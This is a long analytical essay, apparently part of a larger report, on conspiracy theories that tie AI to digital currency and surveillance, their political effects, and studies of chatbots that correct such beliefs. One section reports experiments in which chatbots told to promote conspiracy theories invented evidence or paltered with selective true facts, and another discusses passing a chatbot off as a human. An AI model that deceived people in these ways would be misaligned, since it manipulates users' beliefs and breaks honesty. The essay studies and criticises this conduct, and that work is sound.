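None of the studies of AI beliefs reports a question about digital currency or about whether AI, money, devices and limits on movement are parts of one plan. The studies therefore cannot show how many people believe the combined story, whether that number is growing, or which part people usually accept first.

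Combining separate polls would not answer these questions. If 40 percent of people feared an AI takeover and 40 percent feared that a digital currency would let the state control their spending, anywhere from zero to 40 percent could fear both, and many of those people might see the two dangers as unrelated. The results would also depend on which claims the researchers included, as Enders and colleagues found with other theories.

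To measure belief in the combined story, researchers would have to ask whether people think its parts are connected. They could list a cyberattack on banks, a digital currency trial, a digital identity scheme and a set of traffic cameras, and ask what best explains why all four are happening. The answers could be coincidence, separate organisations acting for their own reasons, a policy that governments openly coordinate, a secret plan, or "don't know". People who chose the secret plan could then say who they think is behind it, and whether they think AI is the planners' tool or one of the planners.

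The choice of participants would matter as much as the wording. Zhao, Stein and Lin and their colleagues all recruited people who had signed up for paid surveys or followed a link. A random sample of the population could show how common the story is, and repeated surveys of the same people could show how they come to believe it. Some may start with prophecy and add AI later, while others may start with a grievance about lockdowns or an investment in cryptocurrency.

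## What have the stories changed in politics and in the debate about AI?

Fears about digital money entered American election campaigns in 2023. By the summer of 2026, several states had passed laws against central bank digital currencies (CBDCs), and Congress had temporarily barred the Federal Reserve from issuing one. It is harder to establish whether the combined story influenced these laws, because a lawmaker can oppose a CBDC without believing in a global plot.

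### From campaign speeches to law

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, was among the first to act against CBDCs. He signed Senate Bill 7054 in May 2023, days before announcing his run for president. According to RUSI, most Florida officials backed him and saw the currencies as an attempt by the Biden administration to gain more control over citizens. The administration had ordered research into a digital dollar in 2022, but the Federal Reserve had said that it did not intend to issue one without clear support from Congress and the president.

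Other politicians made similar claims.

| Politician | Claim about CBDCs | What the claim alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Ron DeSantis | The Biden administration wanted one to gain control | A motive, in a named government |
| Vivek Ramaswamy | They endanger liberty, as he says he explained to Trump | A power |
| Robert F. Kennedy Jr. | The government could watch and control people | A power |
| Donald Trump | The government "could take your money and you wouldn't even know it's gone" | A power, with a hint of hidden intent |
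| Nigel Farage | The state would gain total control over people's lives | A power |

None of the five statements mentions a world plan. Trump's remark "You know what 'they' are doing" hints at one, but RUSI reads it as an attempt to make the issue partisan, so "they" may have meant the Democrats.

The Florida law is also weaker than its reputation suggests. It changed the definition of money in Florida's commercial code, which governs private business deals, so that a CBDC does not count as money there. It does not prohibit the use of CBDCs in the state, although RUSI writes that it does. A state cannot stop the federal government from issuing a currency. In 2024, North Carolina's legislature overrode the governor's veto to bar state agencies from accepting payments in a CBDC.

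The clearest case of a fear changing a bill's outcome is in South Dakota. In March 2023, Governor Kristi Noem vetoed a technical update to the state's commercial code because she thought it would make a federal digital currency easier to adopt. The lawyers who had drafted the update replied that it neither created nor endorsed one. Noem's stated worry was future federal overreach, a common concern in American politics that does not depend on stories about bankers in Davos.

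Privacy was also central to the argument in Congress. Tom Emmer, who sponsored the House bill, has argued that a CBDC could let the government watch people's payments and cut off unpopular activities unless it was designed to work like cash. His bill exempted a digital dollar with the full privacy of coins and banknotes. Someone who thought digital money was the last stage of a global takeover would have little reason to want that exemption. Trump's executive order gives privacy, financial stability and national sovereignty as the reasons for its ban. The appeal to sovereignty could attract people who fear a world government, but it is also an ordinary reason to keep control of a currency.

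Commercial interests may also explain some of the opposition to a digital dollar. RUSI notes that DeSantis and Senator Ted Cruz had worked closely with groups such as the Blockchain Association and the American Bankers Association, whose members could lose business to a digital dollar. Trump reportedly owned about $3 million in cryptocurrencies when he promised to block a digital dollar. The ban that became law was part of a housing act, so lawmakers may have voted for it for reasons unrelated to digital money.

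The combined story may still have helped, for example by prompting many people to write to lawmakers demanding a ban. Showing this would require those messages, or testimony from lawmakers that they acted on them. Similar wording in a newsletter and a speech is not enough, since the wording of both could have come from the Cato Institute.

### Forty thousand acres in Utah

The dispute over AI data centres shows more clearly how claims about hidden plans affect people. In April 2026 Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from *Shark Tank*, announced Stratos, a 40,000-acre data centre campus in Box Elder County, Utah. The site was nearly as big as Washington, D.C. According to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*, the project would have used more than twice as much energy as the whole state.

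Hundreds of people protested when the county approved the project, saying officials had pushed it through without consulting them properly. Elsewhere, residents object to higher electricity bills, strain on the water supply, noise and air pollution. According to the monitoring group Data Center Watch, cited in The Next Web (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed dozens of American projects in 2025, worth more than $150 billion in potential investment. In a Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area.

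These objections are about things people can measure or look up, such as a bill, a well or the minutes of a county meeting. Their strength varies from place to place, because a centre's effect on water depends on how it is cooled and its effect on bills depends on who pays for new power lines. They worked in Utah, at least. After local activists and Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, criticised the project, O'Leary said in early June that he would shrink it by 75 percent.

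### Are the centres built to watch everyone?

Tom DeWeese has campaigned for years against Agenda 21, a United Nations programme on sustainable development that he regards as a plan for global government. According to the summary of his August article in The New American, *Are AI and its Massive Data Centers the Answer* (DeWeese, 2026), the reason for the centres is to collect data on "every single American". He develops the argument in an October column for the conservative site RenewAmerica, *AI* (DeWeese, 2026). Two weeks later, The New American published his article under nearly the same title, *AI — New Infrastructure or Threat to Human Society?* (DeWeese, 2026).

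DeWeese's October column contains every part of the combined story. He writes that the centres will form a "digital control grid" holding records of everyone's health, payments, meals and journeys. He says that digital identity will be used to track people, digital currency will replace cash, and officials will be able to close an account and take the money. He connects this to the Great Reset and wrongly attributes the slogan about owning nothing to Klaus Schwab.

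His main evidence is the size of data centers. He argues that storing so much information takes a lot of space, and "That's why Data Centers are so huge!" A rough calculation shows why this is wrong.

1. Suppose the planners keep one gigabyte a year on each of about 340 million Americans, which is ample for a person's payments, messages and locations.
2. That makes 340 million gigabytes, which would fit on about 11,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.
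3. A tall storage cabinet holds several hundred such drives, so the whole collection would fit in roughly 20 cabinets.
4. At about 10 watts each, the drives would use as much electricity as 100 homes.

Continuous video of every American would need thousands of times more storage space, but nobody has cameras that follow everyone all day. AI data centres are large mainly because they contain huge numbers of processors for training and running models. These processors need a great deal of power and cooling, so the strain on the grid that DeWeese complains about is a sign of computing rather than storage.

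The calculation also shows that a government that wanted such files would not need a new building. DeWeese is right that AI makes surveillance cheaper, and processors used to answer customers' questions could be used to search police video instead. He mentions more than 120,000 cameras from Flock, whose network the Texas officer searched, though he claims that they record everything people "do, think, and say". A resident who worries about police use of a local data centre could reasonably ask who its customers will be.

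### "Two cells inside of Utah"

O'Leary also alleged secret influence. On 11 May he told Fox Business host Maria Bartiromo that his team had examined internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates. An internet address can suggest where a device is connected, but not who is paying its user.

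Both groups denied the claim. NPR reporters checked the nonprofit's tax records for *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in the previous decade. It is therefore very unlikely that the nonprofit has long received millions of dollars from China, although records from 2024 cannot rule out a payment in 2026. A Washington Post investigation found little or no evidence for O'Leary's claims, according to Gizmodo's *Shark Tank Star Is Fighting Phantom Bots*.

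According to the complaint in *Alliance for a Better Utah v. O'Leary* (2026), he nevertheless repeated the accusation in at least ten media appearances and called it "irrefutable fact". The groups sent him a legal demand on 5 June. On 25 June he wrote that he had no evidence that either group, or the two founders he had named, received money from China or its ruling party.

Bartiromo apologised the next day, as KSL's *Data center opponents sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News* reports. Todd Weiler, a Utah state senator who had shared the allegation, wrote, "Oops. I was duped. Sorry everyone." The groups and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox for defamation in July. They allege that they lost clients, that their fundraising suffered and that they still face threats to their safety. O'Leary's lawyer calls the suit a "cash grab" and says O'Leary had clarified his remarks and offered to meet the plaintiffs.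 Fox says it corrected the record on every programme involved.

### A real campaign, and how little it did

China has tried to influence this debate. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese technology firm working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and posted comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. Some posts linked to accurate local news reports about electricity auctions.

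Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such threats, said that the debate predated the operation and that his team saw no sign that the operation had succeeded. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also reports that it does not appear to have been effective. OpenAI depends on data centres and would benefit if people distrusted opponents of them, so its finding that the campaign failed is more credible than a claim of success would have been. China ran a similar campaign in 2022, using covert accounts posing as Texans to oppose plants for processing rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, according to the think tank FDD (2026).

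Republicans in Congress claimed more than this evidence shows. On 4 June Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and two colleagues wrote to the director of the FBI and two White House advisers about evidence that "strongly suggests" foreign campaigns against American AI. The letter asked for a briefing on how the administration was investigating, though headlines described it as a demand for an FBI investigation.

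The lawmakers relied on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, and Power the Future, a group that campaigns against environmentalists. According to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, these reports cite funding relationships, similar messages and shared ideology. Similar messages are poor evidence of coordination here, because people in many towns are complaining about the same electricity prices.

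Senator Tom Cotton made a more careful request, asking the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence but accepting that Americans "certainly have valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources (Senator Cotton's office, 2026).

Richards (2026) reviews the evidence in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, published on the website Tech Policy Press. He focuses on an analysis by Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, which the New York Times had used for a July article. The posts Alethea collected are real, but nearly all of them repeat or translate American journalism, such as thermal images of data centres that the broadcaster PBS had already shown. Much of the material was for readers outside the United States.

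Alethea warns of stalled permits and "radicalized opposition" in its analysis, but told Richards that the analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". Richards argues that labelling both fabricated material and accurate news "foreign influence" makes genuine opposition look suspect. His objection is sound, but it applies less to the accounts that OpenAI found. A post can be accurate and still mislead people about who wrote it, and voters have a legitimate interest in knowing that a supposed neighbour is a contractor in China.

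| | "The centres are a control grid" | "The opposition is a foreign operation" |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden actor | Global planners, through governments and companies | China, through local groups |
| Documented part | Police and companies collect a great deal of data | Covert accounts criticised data centres |
| Missing part | Proof that companies built the centres for surveillance | Proof that the accounts or foreign money created the opposition |
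| Evidence that could supply it | Contracts or internal plans that state this purpose | Payments or instructions to organisers |

Each side sees the weakness in the other's story. *Data Center Gaslighting* (Dragu, 2026), another article in The New American, rejects talk of foreign actors as a way to dismiss real resistance. DeWeese also defends the protesters, but says that "corporate forces" created the Chinese story to stop them. Many investors who repeat that story do have money in AI, and their shared interest is enough to explain why it appeals to them. O'Leary's accusation did more immediate damage than DeWeese's because O'Leary named people, which also let others check the claim and sue him.

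### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of machines ending humanity draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments on 10,800 people recruited online between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

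Each participant read either five headlines with their opening lines or none. One group saw only warnings of catastrophe, another only present harms, and a third only benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

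Reading the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows how the same headlines changed people's ratings of present harms, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant |
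| Their likelihood, 1 to 10 | Up 0.36, not significant | Up 0.07, not significant |
| Their impact, 1 to 10 | Down 0.42, borderline | Up 0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 predictions in advance, and about three would look significant at the usual 5 percent level by luck alone. The fall of 0.42 is the only result that suggests a distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. There, people also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

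This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but weaker evidence about attention over months or years. Ratings also don't require participants to prioritize, so they can give every danger a 9, whereas a parliament has limited time and a regulator has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments leave open whether such stories affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

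The experiments did not test the combined story either, because the headlines were about AI, not digital money or secret planners. Hoes and Gilardi measured belief in conspiracies as one of their 19 outcomes but did not report the result in their article. They have published their data, so another researcher could check whether warnings about AI make people more likely to believe in conspiracies.

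People who worry about catastrophe welcomed the finding. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as evidence that people who take one danger from AI seriously tend to take others seriously too. But the post objects to the phrase "sci-fi doom", which Hoes used to announce the result.

### Guilt by association

People could take arguments about AI risk less seriously if they associate them with the combined story. A politician who has heard about rogue machines mainly from prophecy blogs might dismiss Carlsmith's argument without reading it. The association could also help, since a reader who becomes interested in AI through a story about bankers may go on to read about misaligned systems.

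Critics describe arguments about AI risk in unflattering terms. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how to assess AI risks, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called talk of existential risk "fearmongering", and critics in the Washington Post who said it sounded "closer to a religion than research". Will Douglas Heaven similarly compares AGI with a conspiracy theory. These examples show that people try to discredit the arguments this way, but not that readers are persuaded.

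In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), the psychologist Michael Wood tested whether calling an idea a "conspiracy theory" makes people believe it less. He asked 150 people to rate a list of theories, and they found the theories no less likely when he called them "conspiracy theories" than when he called them "ideas". In a second experiment, 802 people read a mock news report about corruption, and the label again made no difference. This suggests that the label discredits an idea less than one might expect. But Wood did not test ideas about AI, and people may be put off more by sharing a cause with those they distrust than by a label.

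In 2026 some arguments about AI risk were linked to foreign influence. According to Gizmodo, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report counted Senator Bernie Sanders as part of the Chinese influence campaign because he had hosted a panel on "the existential threat of AI" with two professors from China. Scientists from rival countries have often discussed shared dangers, including nuclear weapons, and their presence at a public event is not evidence of a covert operation. In July Rep. Gooden widened the accusation beyond data centres. His office's *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy* describes his request that the Justice Department investigate foreign-linked nonprofits and "obscure funding streams" that shape the debate about AI. Foreign funding of lobbying is a fair subject for disclosure rules, but such an investigation could make researchers reluctant to work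 with Chinese colleagues on safety.

The evidence that the stories widen the audience for AI risk is no better. DeWeese tells his readers that AI is dangerous because of the people who control it, so they may come away wanting fewer data centres without ever having heard of misalignment. Researchers could settle part of the question by giving two groups the same short argument about misaligned AI, showing one group a story about digital money and secret planners alongside it, and comparing how convincing each group found the argument.

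### Threats and attacks

RUSI cites a King's College London study in which about 24 percent of people in Britain said they would join protests or rallies against a digital pound. Of those, 15 percent thought violence at such protests would be acceptable, which is nearly 4 percent of the population. People often say in surveys that they would do things they would never actually do. Only a few of the would-be protesters read newspapers that promote conspiracy theories.

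Courts have jailed people for attacks connected to related theories. In December 2016 a man who believed in Pizzagate fired a rifle inside a Washington restaurant where he expected to find captive children, and a federal judge sentenced him to four years in prison. In the spring of 2020 arsonists burned dozens of British phone masts. A Liverpool court jailed one of them, who had been reading theories about 5G, for three years. Nobody was hurt in either case.

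Neither man was acting on a story about AI or digital money. Their cases show that a false theory can lead someone to violence, but not how often the combined story does. The Utah complaint alleges threats against people whom O'Leary, a businessman, had called Chinese agents on national television, so the alleged danger there came from his accusation. To connect an attack on a data centre or a bank with the combined story, investigators would need evidence that the attacker believed the story and acted because of it, such as a confession or private messages. The Philadelphia police bulletin about data centres contained no such evidence.

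## Can the false parts be corrected without losing the true ones?

The claim that AI will control everyone through digital money combines documented facts with guesses and errors. A flat denial would contradict the record on surveillance and frozen accounts, and a listener who knows that record would have good reason to ignore the rest of the denial. A good correction lowers belief in the false parts without lowering belief in the true ones, but most experiments have measured only whether belief falls.

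### Eight minutes with a chatbot

Many psychologists thought that facts rarely change the minds of committed believers. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

1. Each participant described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
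3. The chatbot argued against the theory for three rounds, about eight minutes in all, and answered the participant's own evidence. A control group talked to it about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats.
4. The participant rated the sentence again.

Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was just as large two months later. In the first of the two main studies, 27 percent of the people who discussed their theory with the chatbot ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Nearly three-quarters of the people in the first group still did not reject their theory. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

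Other methods have had smaller effects. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled experiments on almost 28,000 people and found a small average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Its author, Stasielowicz, said in the PsyPost article *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* that checking specific dates, quotations and numbers tends to work better than ridicule or general rules of scepticism.

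The chatbot's advantage also seems to come from specific evidence. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same team tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. The chatbot still reduced belief when it was brief, when it told people it would try to change their minds, and when it offered facts without trying to persuade. It failed only when the researchers told it to persuade people without using counterevidence.

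### Asking questions instead

*Street epistemology* means asking people how they reached a belief and how reliable that method was, without arguing against them. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that asked people for their reasons and then for their doubts, and supplied no facts of its own. Belief in conspiracy theories fell among people who talked to the chatbot, and also among people who only wrote down either their doubts or their reasons for believing.

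This seems to conflict with *Just the facts*, but some of the fall in ratings may have happened anyway. Meyer and colleagues had no untreated control group, and they chose a theory that each person had rated at least 6 out of 10. People often give a less extreme answer the second time they are asked.

The method also lowered belief in ordinary statements about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, by about as much. Someone who used it to reflect on whether carmakers sell drivers' locations might also become less sure that they do. The questions had no significant effect on the third of participants most inclined to believe in conspiracies.

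### A chatbot that argues for the theory

The technique can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then told a chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the four experiments they allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

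| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2, by contrast, mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the contrast shows that developers can build a capable chatbot that resists such instructions. The experiment measured what a dishonest operator could achieve, not what ordinary users encounter when they ask a question.

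A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

The third row of the table matters most for partly true stories. Even when the researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate, it still raised belief slightly, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and omitting their context. Misleading people with true statements is called *paltering*. A chatbot could quote Agustín Carstens on "absolute control", describe the frozen Canadian accounts and mention China's expiring money without writing one false sentence. If it left out the American ban on a CBDC, the reader would still be misled.

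A correction can also mislead while saying only true things. Someone could cite the European draft law against programmable money, omit India's plans for its digital rupee, and leave the reader wrongly thinking that no central bank wants programmable money. Checking the reply sentence by sentence would not catch the omission.

### When true beliefs fall too

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong either nothing or social media posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, or reports about misinformation. Participants then rated several true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, most of the posts made people less likely to believe the false claims, but also the true ones. The effects in Hong Kong were mostly too small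 to distinguish from chance. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, both effects had disappeared.

Not everyone accepts that corrections generally make people more sceptical of true claims too. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, points out that a study's design can produce this extra scepticism, for example by showing people mostly false items. It also cites a meta-analysis which found that *inoculation*, or warning people about misleading techniques before they meet them, improves their ability to tell true from false overall.

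The ability to tell true claims from false ones is called *discernment*, and a simple measure of it is the gap between a person's ratings of each. Suppose someone rates true claims 70 out of 100 on average and false ones 50. A warning that lowers both ratings by 10 points looks like a success if researchers ask only about the false claims, but the gap is still 20 points. A correction that lowers only the rating for false claims, from 50 to 35, widens the gap to 35 points.

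*True discernment or blind scepticism?* (O'Mahony, Murphy and Linehan, 2024) compared four kinds of training in two studies with 1,766 people. Inoculation made people less susceptible to new, implausible conspiracy theories but did not improve their judgement of plausible ones. Only a lesson against blind scepticism improved people's assessment of both kinds. The lesson reminded people not to reject an idea just because someone has labelled it a conspiracy, according to University College Cork's *Critical thinking training can reduce belief in conspiracy theories*. But unlike inoculation, it did not make people less susceptible to the implausible theories.

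Rejecting every conspiracy claim is not a sign of good reasoning either. In the first study of *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* (Robson, Martire and colleagues, 2026), 247 people rated 16 conspiracies that are on the official record and 16 claims without good evidence. Their discernment score was the chance that they would rate a randomly chosen real conspiracy above a randomly chosen unsupported one. The average was 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but the researchers had deliberately recruited many people who believed implausible claims. In two later studies, people who could tell the two kinds apart reasoned better than people who tended to believe everything or to reject everything.

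The closest test of mixed messages is *Would I lie to you?*, in which participants read true and false statements by British politicians, followed by fact-checks of both. Participants then believed the true statements more and the false ones less. Each statement was either true or false, which makes the task easier than correcting a sentence that is half right, but the result suggests that fact-checkers should confirm true claims as well as deny false ones. *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* describes how people took unlabelled headlines to be more accurate when researchers labelled only some of the false ones. Marking the true headlines as verified solved this problem.

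### Correction from the accused

Someone who thinks AI is the planners' tool has an obvious reason to ignore a chatbot's assurances. The experiments have produced conflicting results on how much it matters who or what delivers a correction.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 percent, with no significant difference between the groups. In the "expert" group, 45 percent wrote about their partner as if it were a person, and 21 percent suspected it was an AI.

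*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 554 people who believed a conspiracy theory about Covid-19. Their belief fell by 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI and by 13 when they thought it was a person, such as a journalist. Participants saw the AI as less neutral, which seemed to explain much of the gap. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is involved, or that the public has become warier of AI.

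The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If these doubters were the hardest to persuade, removing them made the human label look better. However, their initial beliefs were similar to those of the people who remained.

Accusations of bias similarly make corrections less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. When people first read a strong warning that it was biased against their own party, the correction was 28 percent less effective. These participants wrote more and argued back.

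Distrust therefore makes a correction less effective but doesn't cancel it, at least among people willing to talk to a chatbot. Suspecting that a chatbot favours the other party is also a much milder form of distrust than thinking it belongs to a system of control. Esther Boissin said in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) that the team plans to test an AI that people see as hostile or untrustworthy.

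Ballot and colleagues could pass the chatbot off as a person because their participants had agreed to possible deception. A public campaign that did so would be secretly using AI to change people's minds, and if anyone found out, believers would have a real example to cite. Boissin and colleagues think a human expert could do as well with the same facts, though few people could assemble them as quickly. One honest alternative is for a person to prepare the answer with an AI's help, say so, and give sources that the reader can check without using AI.

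### One claim, one reply

Here is a possible reply to someone who believes that AI will control everyone through a CBDC.

> Some of this is real. Banks already use AI to check payments and refuse suspicious ones. India's central bank wants agencies to be able to limit what people buy with benefits paid in digital rupees, and Chinese cities have given away digital money that expires. Governments can also block people's money without a CBDC, as Canada did to protesters in 2022. But no central bank has announced that it will let AI decide what people may buy. American law bars the Federal Reserve from issuing a CBDC until the end of 2030, and hardly anyone uses the ones in Nigeria and the Bahamas. Payment records don't normally list what you bought. Congress could still lift the ban, and Europe could change its rules. Researchers disagree about whether people could lose control of AI, but that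 danger doesn't depend on a digital currency. If a government ordered an AI system to ration ordinary purchases, I would take your claim much more seriously.

The reply begins with the documented facts so that readers can accept it without rejecting things they know to be true. It corrects the claim with particular cases, such as the American ban and the little-used digital currencies in Nigeria and the Bahamas, because specific evidence was what reduced belief in the chatbot experiments. Unlike a blanket denial, it also identifies an event that would support the believer's view.

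Some evidence supports admitting what is unknown. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a chatbot lowered belief in plots by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and lowered it more than a list of known facts did. Almost nothing was public about the man who shot at Trump, so when discussing that shooting the chatbot relied less on evidence than usual and more often urged caution about what nobody yet knew. Trust in the official explanation of the shooting did not rise significantly, which suggests that people can become less sure of a plot without first coming to trust officials. The researchers did not test the appeal to caution separately,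 so it is unclear how much it contributed.

Nobody has tested the reply above. Researchers could give one group this reply, another a flat denial and a third nothing, then ask every group separate questions about frozen accounts, AI rationing and future laws. The reply would succeed if belief in AI rationing fell and belief in the frozen accounts did not.

### Who decides what needs correcting?

A government or company could use the same methods to wear down critics who are right. Meyer and colleagues warn that chatbots could lead people to doubt true political beliefs, even without inventing facts.

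Even careful researchers can make questionable choices about what counts as a conspiracy theory. The supplement to *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* includes instructions for deciding which participants believed one, and these list the claim that Covid-19 "was released from a lab" as an example. The instructions for the chatbot describe the laboratory theory as "highly disputed", yet the chatbot's task was to persuade people to stop believing whichever theory they had named. A disputed explanation may be wrong, but an honest correction would aim to leave people uncertain about it.

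Defenders can point to a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which a chatbot did not significantly reduce participants' belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. But only about 1 percent of participants named a real conspiracy, so the estimate is very imprecise. MK Ultra is also an easy case, because the official record confirms it and the chatbot's training data covered it. A real plot that is still hidden would be much harder, since most of the training data about it would repeat the denials.

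Another reply is that the danger comes from teaching people to reject all conspiracy theories, and that programmes can teach them to tell true ones from false ones instead. Stasielowicz warns institutions against automatically dismissing discussion, because some conspiracy theories are right. Operators could also publish their instructions to the chatbot, let people choose whether to take part, and measure belief in true claims as well as false ones. These safeguards would make misuse easier to spot, but an operator who wanted to silence critics could leave them out.

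A fair programme would also have to correct officials, including those in Western Australia. Contact-tracing data collected there ended up in a murder investigation, so the people who distrusted the app were right on that point.
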